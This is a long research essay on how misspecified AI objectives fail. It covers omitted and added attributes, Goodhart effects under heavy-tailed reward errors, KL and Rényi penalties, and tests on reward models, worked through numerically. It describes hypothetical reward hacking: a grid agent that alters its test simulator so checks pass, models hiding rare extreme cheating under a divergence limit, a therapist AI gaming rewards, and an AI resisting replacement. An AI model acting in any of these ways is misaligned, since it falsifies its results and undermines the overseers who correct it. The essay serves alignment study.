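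People also disagree about which things belong in the product. Hedonists, who think that only conscious experience matters to wellbeing, would see no loss if feelings of love and discovery corresponded to nothing real. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines", which are blissful but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. A hedonist could consider that future much better than a civilization of artists and scientists, but to people who also value knowledge and friendship for their own sake, it would lose almost all its value.

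The value of boredom is open to a similar dispute. On some moral views, each region of space contributes to the total value independently of what happens elsewhere. The best future then consists of the single most valuable use of resources, repeated as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the repeated unit might be a planet with a very long history, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Someone with such a view doesn't object to repetition itself, though they may care a great deal about what is repeated.

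Robin Hanson doubted that Yudkowsky's concept of boredom was the usual human one. He observed that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another reader replied that these people's lives still change more than they appear to, and that the real repetition of a video game would be unbearable. The reply seems right about the extreme case, but Hanson's point makes it harder to say how much variety a good future needs.

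### Would boredom arise anyway?

An AI might explore without having a human concern for novelty, because exploring is useful for almost any goal. An agent that does the same thing forever may never find a better method. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) proposes that human boredom is a signal that helps people choose between using what they know and looking for something better. Some critics of Yudkowsky conclude that any capable agent would acquire boredom because it serves the agent's other goals.

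*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* replies with a textbook problem in which an agent faces many levers that give different rewards and doesn't have time to try them all. The agent should try some of them, estimate how much the rewards vary, and then pull one lever until time runs out.

A simplified calculation shows why exploration ends. Suppose that trying something new costs the agent *c* in reward this turn. It has a probability *p* of revealing an option that pays *d* more per turn, which the agent can then use for its remaining *N* turns. Trying it is worthwhile when

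$$p\,d\,N > c$$

If *c* is 1, *d* is 0.01 and a million turns remain, the agent should keep trying new things until the chance of an improvement falls below one in 10,000. With only 100 turns left, it should not explore, because even a guaranteed improvement would only offset the loss from exploring.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible recipe, never making the same cheesecake twice. During that time, an observer might think it loved variety. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. It would know that humans find this boring, but that would give it no reason to stop.

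An agent can also explore new methods and still produce the same thing. One critic described a gold-mining machine that would get bored with unprofitable research but not with digging holes. The example supports Yudkowsky's argument more than the critic's, because the machine varies its methods only as long as doing so produces more gold, and the gold is always the same.

Another critic expected even a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, to have an interesting history. It would have to do mathematics, develop technology and perhaps prepare to meet aliens. It would also need accurate beliefs, because some contact with reality is useful for almost any goal. The critic thought this future might well contain more of what humans value than all of history so far, though far less than an AI with human values could create. Yudkowsky answered that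 there might be nobody to see it and would certainly be nobody to appreciate it.

Usefulness seems a poor substitute for the human concern. But the reply about levers relies on the assumption that the world eventually stops being surprising. An AI with powerful rivals might have to keep inventing because its rivals would keep changing too. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that nobody can challenge.

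### Slightly wrong everywhere

Katja Grace makes a different objection. Yudkowsky's examples leave out a value completely, and she compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A person who tried to write down all human values might make that mistake. But a machine-learning system trained on pictures of faces usually includes the nostrils, and its faces are slightly off in less obvious ways. If an AI learned human values as well as that, Grace thinks, the result might be a wonderful utopia, even if not the best one.

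Whether small errors are harmless depends on how the AI combines its concerns. Suppose the value of a future is its happiness times its variety, and an AI has one unit of resources to divide between them. An even split is best and gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An AI that also multiplies the two but cares somewhat too much about happiness might choose a 60–40 split, which gives 0.24, or 96 percent of the best result. Grace would then be right that the small error is harmless. An AI that omits variety puts everything into happiness, producing a future with a value of zero.

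An AI could instead care about both happiness and variety but add them, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. Each unit of resources scores higher when spent on happiness, so this AI also spends everything there and achieves zero. Although its weights are almost equal, the outcome is the same as if it had left variety out.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Take any available outcome, however lopsided, in which no attribute can be improved without making another worse. There is an AI that values every attribute and would choose that outcome over all others. Their informal summary, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, gives the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. It may still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction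 entirely.

Cross and colleagues also examine an AI that agrees with people about almost every situation. The AI controls two railway switches, which have four possible combinations of positions. It agrees with the humans about three of them. The fourth causes a crash, which the humans value at 0 and the AI values at 1.

The disagreement matters more the harder the AI optimizes. In one of their models, an AI multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by *e*<sup>*kV*</sup>, where *V* is its value for the outcome and *k* is its optimizing power, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The AI in the example values the other three combinations at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. If all four start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25 percent when *k* is 0, 70 percent when *k* is 10 and 99 percent when *k* is 50.

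These results show that harmful near-matches exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them, as the summary acknowledges. One natural way of estimating that probability, it says, can give an arbitrarily high or low answer depending on how one measures the simplicity of a set of values. So Grace's expectation about learned values could still be correct.

Her comparison with faces has a weakness, though, because an image generator usually produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers freely adjust an image to make a network's neurons respond as strongly as possible, they often get noise and meaningless patterns. A system that is good at producing ordinary examples of something can therefore still be bad at identifying the best one.

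The researcher John Wentworth replies to Grace that nobody knows how to measure "slightly off". Two descriptions of a good future can seem nearly identical to a person but be far apart in the concepts an AI uses, or the reverse. Another researcher answers that image and speech systems learn good measures of similarity from data. Wentworth doubts that this will extend to values, and thinks nobody could tell whether an AI had learned the human measure. Pretraining on human text has probably strengthened Grace's case since then, though it bears more on what AIs know than on what they care about.

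Grace also questions whether an AI with slightly wrong values would take control of the future suddenly and keep them forever. If people could keep correcting it, the outcome would depend on whether they corrected it faster than its influence grew. Carlsmith accepts that optimizing extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a roughly worthless world, but he makes an exception for goals that give real weight to something exactly right. A flawed AI might still produce a good future if some of its goals exactly matched what people want.

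### Which omissions the argument covers

Leaving a concern out of an AI's values would be ruinous if most other good things depend on it, the AI's remaining goals do not supply it, and nobody can correct the AI later. Of Yudkowsky's three examples, consciousness fits these conditions best. Most accounts of a good life require someone to experience it, and an AI that could do its work without consciousness would have no other obvious reason to create any.

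The case for boredom is good but weaker than the case for consciousness. Most people would regard a universe of identical moments as a terrible waste, but they might accept a lot of repetition if each repeated unit were a long and varied life. Contact with reality is the most disputed of the three, because hedonists deny that its loss matters.

The argument probably doesn't apply to the care-home AI's missing concern for privacy. Cameras in every bathroom would harm the residents, but their friendships, health and comfort would still be worth having. Losing privacy, like living with chronic pain, can spoil much of a life without making the rest worthless. Several omissions of this kind could still add up to a very bad future.

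Consciousness and variety are also tacit concerns, so the comparisons developers collect for training contain almost no information about how much weight these concerns should have.

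## When an objective leaves out attributes: the content recommender model

If an outcome's value is the product of how well it satisfies each human concern, omitting almost any concern from an AI's objective is ruinous. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows that an omission can be just as ruinous when value is a sum, if the concerns compete for limited resources and one of them can fall very low.

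The model describes the world by *L* attributes, *s*₁ to *s*<sub>L</sub>. Human utility *U* rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The AI's objective *V* includes only *J* of these attributes, where *J* < *L*, and rises with each of them. Every attribute *i* has a floor *b*ᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

The attributes also draw on the same limited resources. A state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a continuous function that increases with every attribute. Once the resources are fully used, the AI can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

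### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

Theorem 1 says that if the AI settles on a best state by its own objective, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. To prove it, suppose the AI has settled on *s*\* and some unmentioned attribute *k* is still above its floor. Lower *k* by a small amount ε. *V* does not mention *k*, so it stays the same, but *C* falls and leaves some budget to spare. The AI can spend this on raising a mentioned attribute *j* by some small amount δ:

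$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon e_k + \delta e_j, \qquad C(s') \le 0, \qquad V(s') > V(s^*)$$

Here *e*ₖ stands for one unit of attribute *k* and zero of every other attribute. The new state is feasible and has a higher *V*, so *s*\* was not the best state.

The box-moving robot would leave a vase alone if the vase weren't in its path. In this model, the AI has a reason to reduce every attribute its objective leaves out, because keeping an attribute above its minimum takes up budget that the AI could use for the attributes its objective includes.

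### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 does not by itself imply a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition for one, which is that the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact for every utility level *u*. If and only if this condition holds, then for any *u*, however low, a low enough floor under any unmentioned attribute guarantees that full optimization leaves utility no higher than *u*, whichever attributes the objective mentions.

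A compact set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. So if someone keeps changing the world in one direction, they will eventually either exceed the budget or make things worse than *u*, and gains in other attributes cannot make up for an unlimited loss in one.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Utility is *x* + *y*, subject to the constraint 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total utility of 6.64. An AI that maximizes only happiness lowers beauty to its minimum. If that minimum is 0, happiness and total utility are both about 4.25. Lowering the minimum to −100 raises happiness only to about 4.32 and reduces total utility to about −96.

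In another of Neth's examples, the omission does no harm. The budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, human utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the AI's objective includes only *y*. Each unit of *x* that the AI gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much to people, so utility keeps rising however low *x* goes.

The proof that compactness leads to disaster starts with the feasible states worth at least *u*. If they form a compact set, one of them has the highest *V*. If the floor under *k* is low enough, the AI can still lower *k* in that state and raise a mentioned attribute in exchange. The resulting state has a higher *V* than any state worth *u* or more, so an AI that optimizes fully must end up in a state worth less than *u*.

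### A recommender that sees two attributes out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that chooses which posts or videos to show people. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. This limit represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers give the AI an objective that includes only revenue and quality.

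The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. An AI that maximizes the sum of revenue and quality sets both to √50, or about 7.07. If diversity and well-being fall to zero, the total is 14.1.

Before any optimization, the ranking is random or chronological, with plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose it starts with revenue and quality at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6 (these numbers are invented). The table shows an AI that uses up the spare budget first and then takes equally from diversity and well-being.

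| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | AI's objective | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Things improve at first because the ranking had neglected revenue and quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with an attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility a little more budget buys when spent on that attribute:

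$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

In the recommender this equals 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start, moving budget from diversity to revenue adds three times as much utility as it removes. When all four attributes are at 5, moving budget adds no utility. By the fifth row, each transfer takes seven times as much utility from people as it gives them, but the AI's objective still rises, so the AI keeps moving budget.

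The sum of squares fits the theorems only when the attributes are zero or above. Below zero, reducing an attribute increases its square, which uses budget instead of freeing it. The AI would therefore stop at zero even if lower values were possible, so the loss in this example has a limit.

The loss grows with the number of omissions. With *L* attributes under the same budget, the best total is 10√*L*, while an AI that sees *J* of them achieves 10√*J*. An AI that sees two of four attributes achieves 71 percent of the best total, and one that sees four of 100 achieves 20 percent. (An added concern would also take a share of this budget.) *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that as AI agents gain tools, their objectives leave out a larger share of the attributes that matter. Each new tool combines with the others to create many new ways for work to be good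 or bad, while the designers' checks grow at most in proportion to the number of tools. The argument builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who proved that workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure.

### Is compactness the right condition?

Neth thinks compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a high floor can prevent the harm. If happiness and beauty both start at 2 and beauty cannot fall below 0, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. With such a function, every feasible state is worth at least that value, and the feasible states extend downwards without limit when one ignores the floors. But an incomplete objective can still do harm when there is a limit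 to how bad things can get.

He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. By Theorem 1, full optimization then leaves people worse off than when they started. This seems a better description of what people fear, and it applies whether or not utility has a lowest value. But the condition is not necessary for people to end up worse off. The ranking that started at a total of 16 does not satisfy it, because a recommender with no community well-being can still reach 17.3, yet that ranking's total fell to 14.1.

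### Limiting the AI's impact and changing its objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to stop the AI from changing unmentioned attributes. Then, if the designers weigh the mentioned attributes correctly, any gain in the AI's objective is a real gain. The recommender in the table could spend only the unused budget, and would stop in the second row at 19.5.

This requires the AI to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed. It can also be undesirable. According to one of the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS released with *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), an AI that had to keep a growing tree at the same height would have to keep cutting it. The simulated robot that broke a toy train to keep everything as it was had the same problem.

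The other remedy is to update the objective regularly, so that it always mentions the attributes with the highest sensitivity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps then make people better off, until the most sensitive unmentioned attribute is as sensitive as those in the objective. The proof assumes that the AI takes from unmentioned attributes only what it can use. A wasteful AI might destroy an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one, and the only sure protection against that is to switch the AI off immediately. The AI must also change the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and must not stop them from changing its objective.

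Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. In each round, the designers name the most and least sensitive attributes, and the AI improves those two while holding the rest constant. The recommender that starts at 16 gets there in four rounds.

| Attributes named | New value of each | Human utility |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 18.95 |
| Quality and well-being | 4.47 | 19.90 |
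| Revenue and quality | 5 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 20 |

This is difficult because someone has to know the sensitivities, which depend on the true utility function. The same NeurIPS reviewer objected that designers who knew that function could simply give it to the AI. Neth suggests a more modest policy of stopping optimization when things start getting worse and then looking for a better objective. The designers would then need to know only whether life is improving. Even that can be hard to tell if the harm appears late or has several possible causes.

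### Competition, thoroughness and control

Another reviewer thought the result depended heavily on the assumption that *C* rises with every attribute, and this seems right. Human concerns often support one another. If unhappy users leave the site, reducing their well-being also reduces revenue, so an AI that cares only about revenue will preserve some of their well-being to keep them there. This protects users only until the AI finds another way to keep them on the site. The assumption that attributes compete is most plausible for an AI capable enough to find a use for nearly all the time, money and material within its reach.

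The theorems also assume that the AI optimizes fully. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained model almost surely falls short of its objective, because networks, data and computing power are limited. In the recommender table, people become worse off than at the start only after the AI passes 99 percent of its highest possible score. In the example with beauty's floor at −100, an AI that reached 99.99 percent of the greatest possible happiness and sacrificed no more beauty than necessary would leave beauty at about −7. So an AI must be extremely thorough, or wasteful, to cause the worst losses in these examples. This supports designs that deliberately limit optimization, such as the quantilizers that Cross and colleagues recommend, which pick an action from some top share of the options instead of always taking the best one.

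Finally, the theorems assume that nobody intervenes, but in practice developers do. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, in effect changing the objective once things got worse. That worked because users could see the flattery and the model did nothing to prevent its replacement. An AI that needs to keep running to pursue its objective has a reason to resist being replaced, and people may not notice the loss of a tacit concern in time.

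### Objectives that need too much information

A more recent model does not use attributes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences an objective must contain before a very capable AI can safely maximize it. They consider consequentialist objectives, which depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them.

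They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that knows nothing about the world or its designers' wishes will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that expertly maximizes a random score might rearrange the world into something people would find worthless. They choose a safety threshold between these two levels and call any result below it a catastrophe.

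Let *t* be the threshold and *v* the value to be expected from expertly maximizing a random score, plus half its standard deviation. Let *p* be the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

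$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left(t\log_2\frac{t}{v} + (1-t)\log_2\frac{1-t}{1-v}\right)$$

The expression in brackets grows with the difficulty of identifying one safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* arises because the designers choose the objective before the AI learns which outcomes are possible, so they need a long list of safe alternatives. If *t* is 0.5, *v* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a billion, the objective needs about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the objective for a realistic coding agent to need far more, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes.

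They give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and the results of simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. These changes make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designers could fix this fault once they found it, but they could not list every such fault in advance.

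The theorem makes strong assumptions about the AI, including that it knows its environment and fully maximizes a fixed objective. It also assumes that what people want is independent of which outcomes the AI can bring about, and that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Learning that people dislike one broken vase therefore gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this last assumption by putting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, though the values of different groups are still unrelated. They argue that the bound may stay just as high.

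That is hard to accept for human concerns, because a single concern for privacy applies to many situations. The recommender model rests on almost the opposite assumption, since its complete objective is the sum of four numbers. Human values probably lie between these extremes, and language models already learn a great deal about them from text. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to give a powerful AI a fixed objective, but it is weak evidence about how many bits a safe objective would need.

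Weaker optimization helps here too. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designers can provide, some objective within that limit does better than the harmless untrained robot if the AI optimizes it weakly enough. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. The proof assumes that some of the best uninformed strategies sometimes turn out better than others. They also recommend that an AI keep learning what people want while it works, though their theorem does not cover this.

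The theorem also does not directly cover a language model that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning. Such a model is not explicitly maximizing anything when people use it, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

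## When an objective contains something extra, and how the harm compares with omission

An AI can give every human concern its full weight, care about one more thing as well, and still make the world better by human standards as it optimizes harder. Whether it does depends partly on how extreme the extra thing can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this by writing the AI's score *V* as the true value *U* plus an error *X*:

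$$V = U + X$$

In the comments on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue between John Wentworth and Eli Tyre, Kwa explains that *X* can represent either an omission (a part of true value that the score lacks) or an addition (something in the score that people don't value, such as a way to trick the overseer). But the encouraging results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* assume that *U* and *X* are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. That assumption suits additions better. If a score omits privacy, *X* is minus the value of privacy, so *X* falls whenever privacy rises.

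### Rare and common extremes

Suppose an AI picks at random from all the outcomes that score at least *t*. Raising *t* makes it optimize harder. We want to know the average true value of what it picks.

Suppose true value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors might follow the same bell curve, or they might follow a power law in which the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1. The power-law errors vary slightly less, with a standard deviation of 0.87, but extreme values are far more common. One in a thousand power-law errors is larger than 10, compared with fewer than one in 10²³ for the bell curve. Statisticians call the power law heavy-tailed and the bell curve light-tailed.

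| Lowest score accepted | Average true value, light-tailed errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

If true value and error both follow bell curves, a very high score most likely comes from both being high, so harder selection increases both. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from one enormous error. The score is then weak evidence of true value, which falls back toward its average as selection gets harder.

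Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns under fairly general conditions. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then selecting hard enough can raise true value to any level. If errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, true value returns to its starting level while the score grows without limit. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though people end up no worse off than they would be without optimization. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak law, under which too much optimization is useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm.

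The care-home AI's added concern for smiles has a light tail as long as only residents' smiles count, because forty people can smile only so much. An added concern for thank-you messages would have a heavier tail, because families might send a few dozen a week but a program could send billions.

### Why the usual penalty can fail

The usual penalty for moving a language model away from its original behaviour is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new probability *p* of each answer with the original probability *p*₀:

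$$D_{KL} = \sum p \log \frac{p}{p_0}$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original. This result doesn't require independence.

For example, under the power law from the table, one answer in a billion originally has an error above 1,000. If the model changes so that one answer in a hundred does, those answers have an average error of 1,500, so the average score rises by about 15, and the divergence is about 0.15. If the model instead makes one answer in 100,000 have an error above a million, the average score again rises by about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. The other 99,999 answers stay the same, so true value hardly changes.

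This trick does not work with light tails. If the chance of an error above *x* were *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>, either change would raise the score by about 10 and produce a divergence of about 10.

Training may not find a model that scores this well, even if one is possible. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both grow, in which case true value might grow too. They worry more about what happens when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level. A model could then raise its score by making its rare cheating more extreme, and stay within the limit by letting the quality of its other answers decline.

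Capping the score removes the heavy tail. But some real goals are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with a capped reward would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

The Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in probability more heavily, may work better as a penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. One version is the logarithm of the sum of *p*²/*p*₀. In the example above, it is about 11.5 for the answers with errors above 1,000 and 18.4 for those above a million, so exploiting the more extreme errors brings a larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this kind of divergence keeps the score finite for a family of heavy tails that thin out faster than a power law, but a finite score can still be mostly error. In their experiments, the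 Rényi penalty also kept the learned score closer to a better measure of quality than the KL penalty did.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a closely related penalty that applies to the situations an AI reaches as well as its actions. They prove that if the penalty is strong enough, optimizing a score that correlates with true reward under ordinary behaviour can improve true reward. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

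### Tests on two reward models

To find out whether real scores have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also gave Starling 16,000 short texts written by a version of Meta's Llama.

The small model's scores on random text roughly followed a bell curve, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail. The result on Llama's text matters more because that text is much closer to what a model produces in training.

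Sampling rarely turns up extreme cases, so the researchers also used a search method to find strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text. But Llama was so unlikely to write this string that producing it one percent of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02, too little to make this kind of exploit worthwhile.

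This is reassuring about these two models, but both are old and small by the standards of 2026, and the search tried only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The researchers measured the tail of the score rather than the tail of the error, because nobody knows the true value of each text. A light-tailed score usually implies light-tailed errors, since a heavy tail in the error would show up in the score unless a heavy tail in the true value cancelled it.

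### When errors go with bad outcomes

Light-tailed errors guarantee rising true value only if they are independent of it, and they often aren't. In the same comments, Kwa calls independence "probably the biggest weakness" of an earlier version of the work. Another commenter objects to writing the score as true value plus an error, because this suggests that the score always contains true value, when the two might be almost unrelated outside the training situations. Kwa replies that a score trained to match true value will share real features with it.

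Selecting for high scores can fail even when the errors average zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is exact whenever true value is above 1 or below −1. Between those limits, its errors follow a bell curve and vary twice as much as true value does. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outcomes with large positive errors, and selecting harder cannot raise average true value above 1.

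Errors can also make selection harmful. If true value and error follow bell curves and may be correlated, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that at high scores each extra point brings

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

points of true value, where *a* is the variance of true value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. They assume that true value varies more than the error does, which keeps this fraction positive. But suppose that *a* is 1 and *b* is 4. If the error is independent, *c* is 0 and each point of score brings a fifth of a point of true value. If *c* is −1.5, each point of score costs a quarter of a point. No heavy tail is involved. The error simply tends to be large where true value is low, as it would be if an added concern competed with human ones for the same resources.

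Majka and El-Mhamdi also study heavy-tailed errors that are larger when true value is low. In this case, true value falls to its minimum as the score rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so tail thickness alone does not reliably indicate the danger.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows that even limited errors can do harm. A model can give one of three answers, and its score depends 60 percent on true quality and 40 percent on a spurious feature.

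| Answer | Original frequency | True quality | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare and poor | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score looks useful because it ranks the two common answers correctly. Under the usual formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty, a penalty strength of 0.05 raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.86, because the good answer replaces the fair one. At a strength of 0.002, average quality falls to 0.40, because the model gives the poor answer almost every time.

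Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why, in earlier experiments, optimizing hard for small reward models eventually made answers worse, even though the reward models they tested had light tails. Text may produce a large error because it has features that people actively dislike.

### Means treated as ends

A small extra reward can also do great harm if the AI can collect it repeatedly. In the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues, the agent gave up an end worth 1,000 points and stayed at the means forever, because the learned score wrongly included 50 points for each step there.

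A much smaller mistake would have been enough. Suppose the score awards *x* points per step at the means and is otherwise correct. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average and collects *x* + 1,000. It does better by staying put when

$$x > \frac{x + 1{,}000}{102}, \qquad \text{or } x > 9.9$$

An award of 10 points, one percent of what the end is worth, therefore makes the agent give up on the end. If the chance of leaving the ordinary state were one in 10,000, just over a tenth of a point would be enough.

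Marklund and colleagues measure the mistake by how far the learned reward has shifted from the true reward *r* towards the long-run value *L* of being in a state:

$$\hat r = (1 - m)\,r + m\,L$$

In the example with a one-in-a-hundred chance, the agent gets stuck once *m* exceeds about 1.1 percent. For any fixed amount of mixing, however slight, the agent provably gets stuck if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

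In an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the end was hard to revisit and the means was easy to linger at. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People preferred clips in which the character made progress, so the learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed there.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could fail similarly. In treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients often practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If a learned score rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist scores best by arranging one-minute successes indefinitely. Even a goal of shutting down could go wrong, because a system rewarded for each step towards shutdown might stay on to keep taking such steps.

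A provider would presumably notice and correct the therapist's failure, but a similar one might follow. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), describes a more general remedy. The remedy is to assume that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the rewards along the way plus the value of where it ends, and to learn the two separately. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating them perfectly may be too difficult, and their example shows that even a small error can cause harm.

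*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a poor answer can also slow learning when another answer scores higher. If the poor answer scores above the model's current average, training may move the model towards it and keep it there for a while. More training can eventually fix this, but it cannot help the agent at the means, because that agent already gets the highest learned score it can.

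### One omission against one addition

To compare the two errors, suppose humans have four equally important concerns and an AI divides a fixed budget among the concerns in its objective. In one version, the objective leaves out one of the four. As the theorem on omitted attributes predicts, the AI lets that concern fall to its minimum, which we take to be zero. In another version, the objective includes all four concerns and one that humans don't have.

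**Value is a sum and returns diminish.** As in the recommender model, the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, so each further unit of an attribute uses more of that 100 than the last. The best total is again 20, with each attribute at 5. If the AI omits one attribute, it sets the other three to √(100/3), or 5.77, and the total is 17.3.

Now give the extra concern a weight of *w*, where each human concern has a weight of 1. To maximize a weighted sum under this budget, an AI should make each attribute proportional to its weight. Let each human attribute be *k* and the extra one *wk*. Then

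$$4k^2 + w^2k^2 = 100, \qquad k = \frac{10}{\sqrt{4 + w^2}}, \qquad U = 4k = \frac{40}{\sqrt{4 + w^2}}$$

With a weight of 1, people get 40/√5, or 17.9, which is slightly better than with an omission. The two errors do equal harm when *w* is about 1.15. Above that, the addition is worse, and the harm grows with *w*. People get 14.1 when *w* is 2 and only 3.9 when it is 10. The harm from an omission can't grow this way, because the omitted concern's weight is already zero and any lower weight would be a reversed sign.

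**Value is a product.** People may need all four concerns together, just as discoveries and friendships may matter only if someone is conscious. Under the same budget, the best product is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. An AI that omits one concern sets it to zero, so the product is zero.

Suppose the AI maximizes the product of the four human attributes and the extra one. The product is largest when the budget is split equally, so each of the five squares is 20. The four human attributes are then √20 each, and their product is 20 × 20 = 400. People lose 36 percent of the best possible value but keep some of each attribute.

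The AI might instead calculate the human product correctly and add the extra concern to it. With a weight of 1, the extra concern does almost no harm, and people keep 624.98 of their 625. But if the weight is more than about 74, the AI maximizes its objective by spending its whole budget on the extra concern, and people get nothing.

**Value is a sum and returns don't diminish.** Here the attributes themselves, rather than their squares, add up to at most 20. People are equally happy with any division of the 20 among the four concerns, because they care only about the total. Omitting one concern doesn't harm them, because the AI divides that concern's share among the other three.

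An added concern can leave people with nothing. If the extra concern has a weight of 1.01, the AI scores 1.01 for each unit of budget it spends on that concern and 1 for each unit it spends on anything else, so it spends all 20 units on the extra concern. With a weight of 0.99, it would spend nothing on the extra concern and people would get 20.

| How concerns combine | Best possible | One omission | One addition |
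|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, diminishing returns | 20 | 17.3 | 17.9 (equal weight) |
| Product, diminishing returns | 625 | 0 | 400 (equal weight, multiplied in) |
| Sum, constant returns | 20 | 20 | 0 (weight slightly above the rest) |

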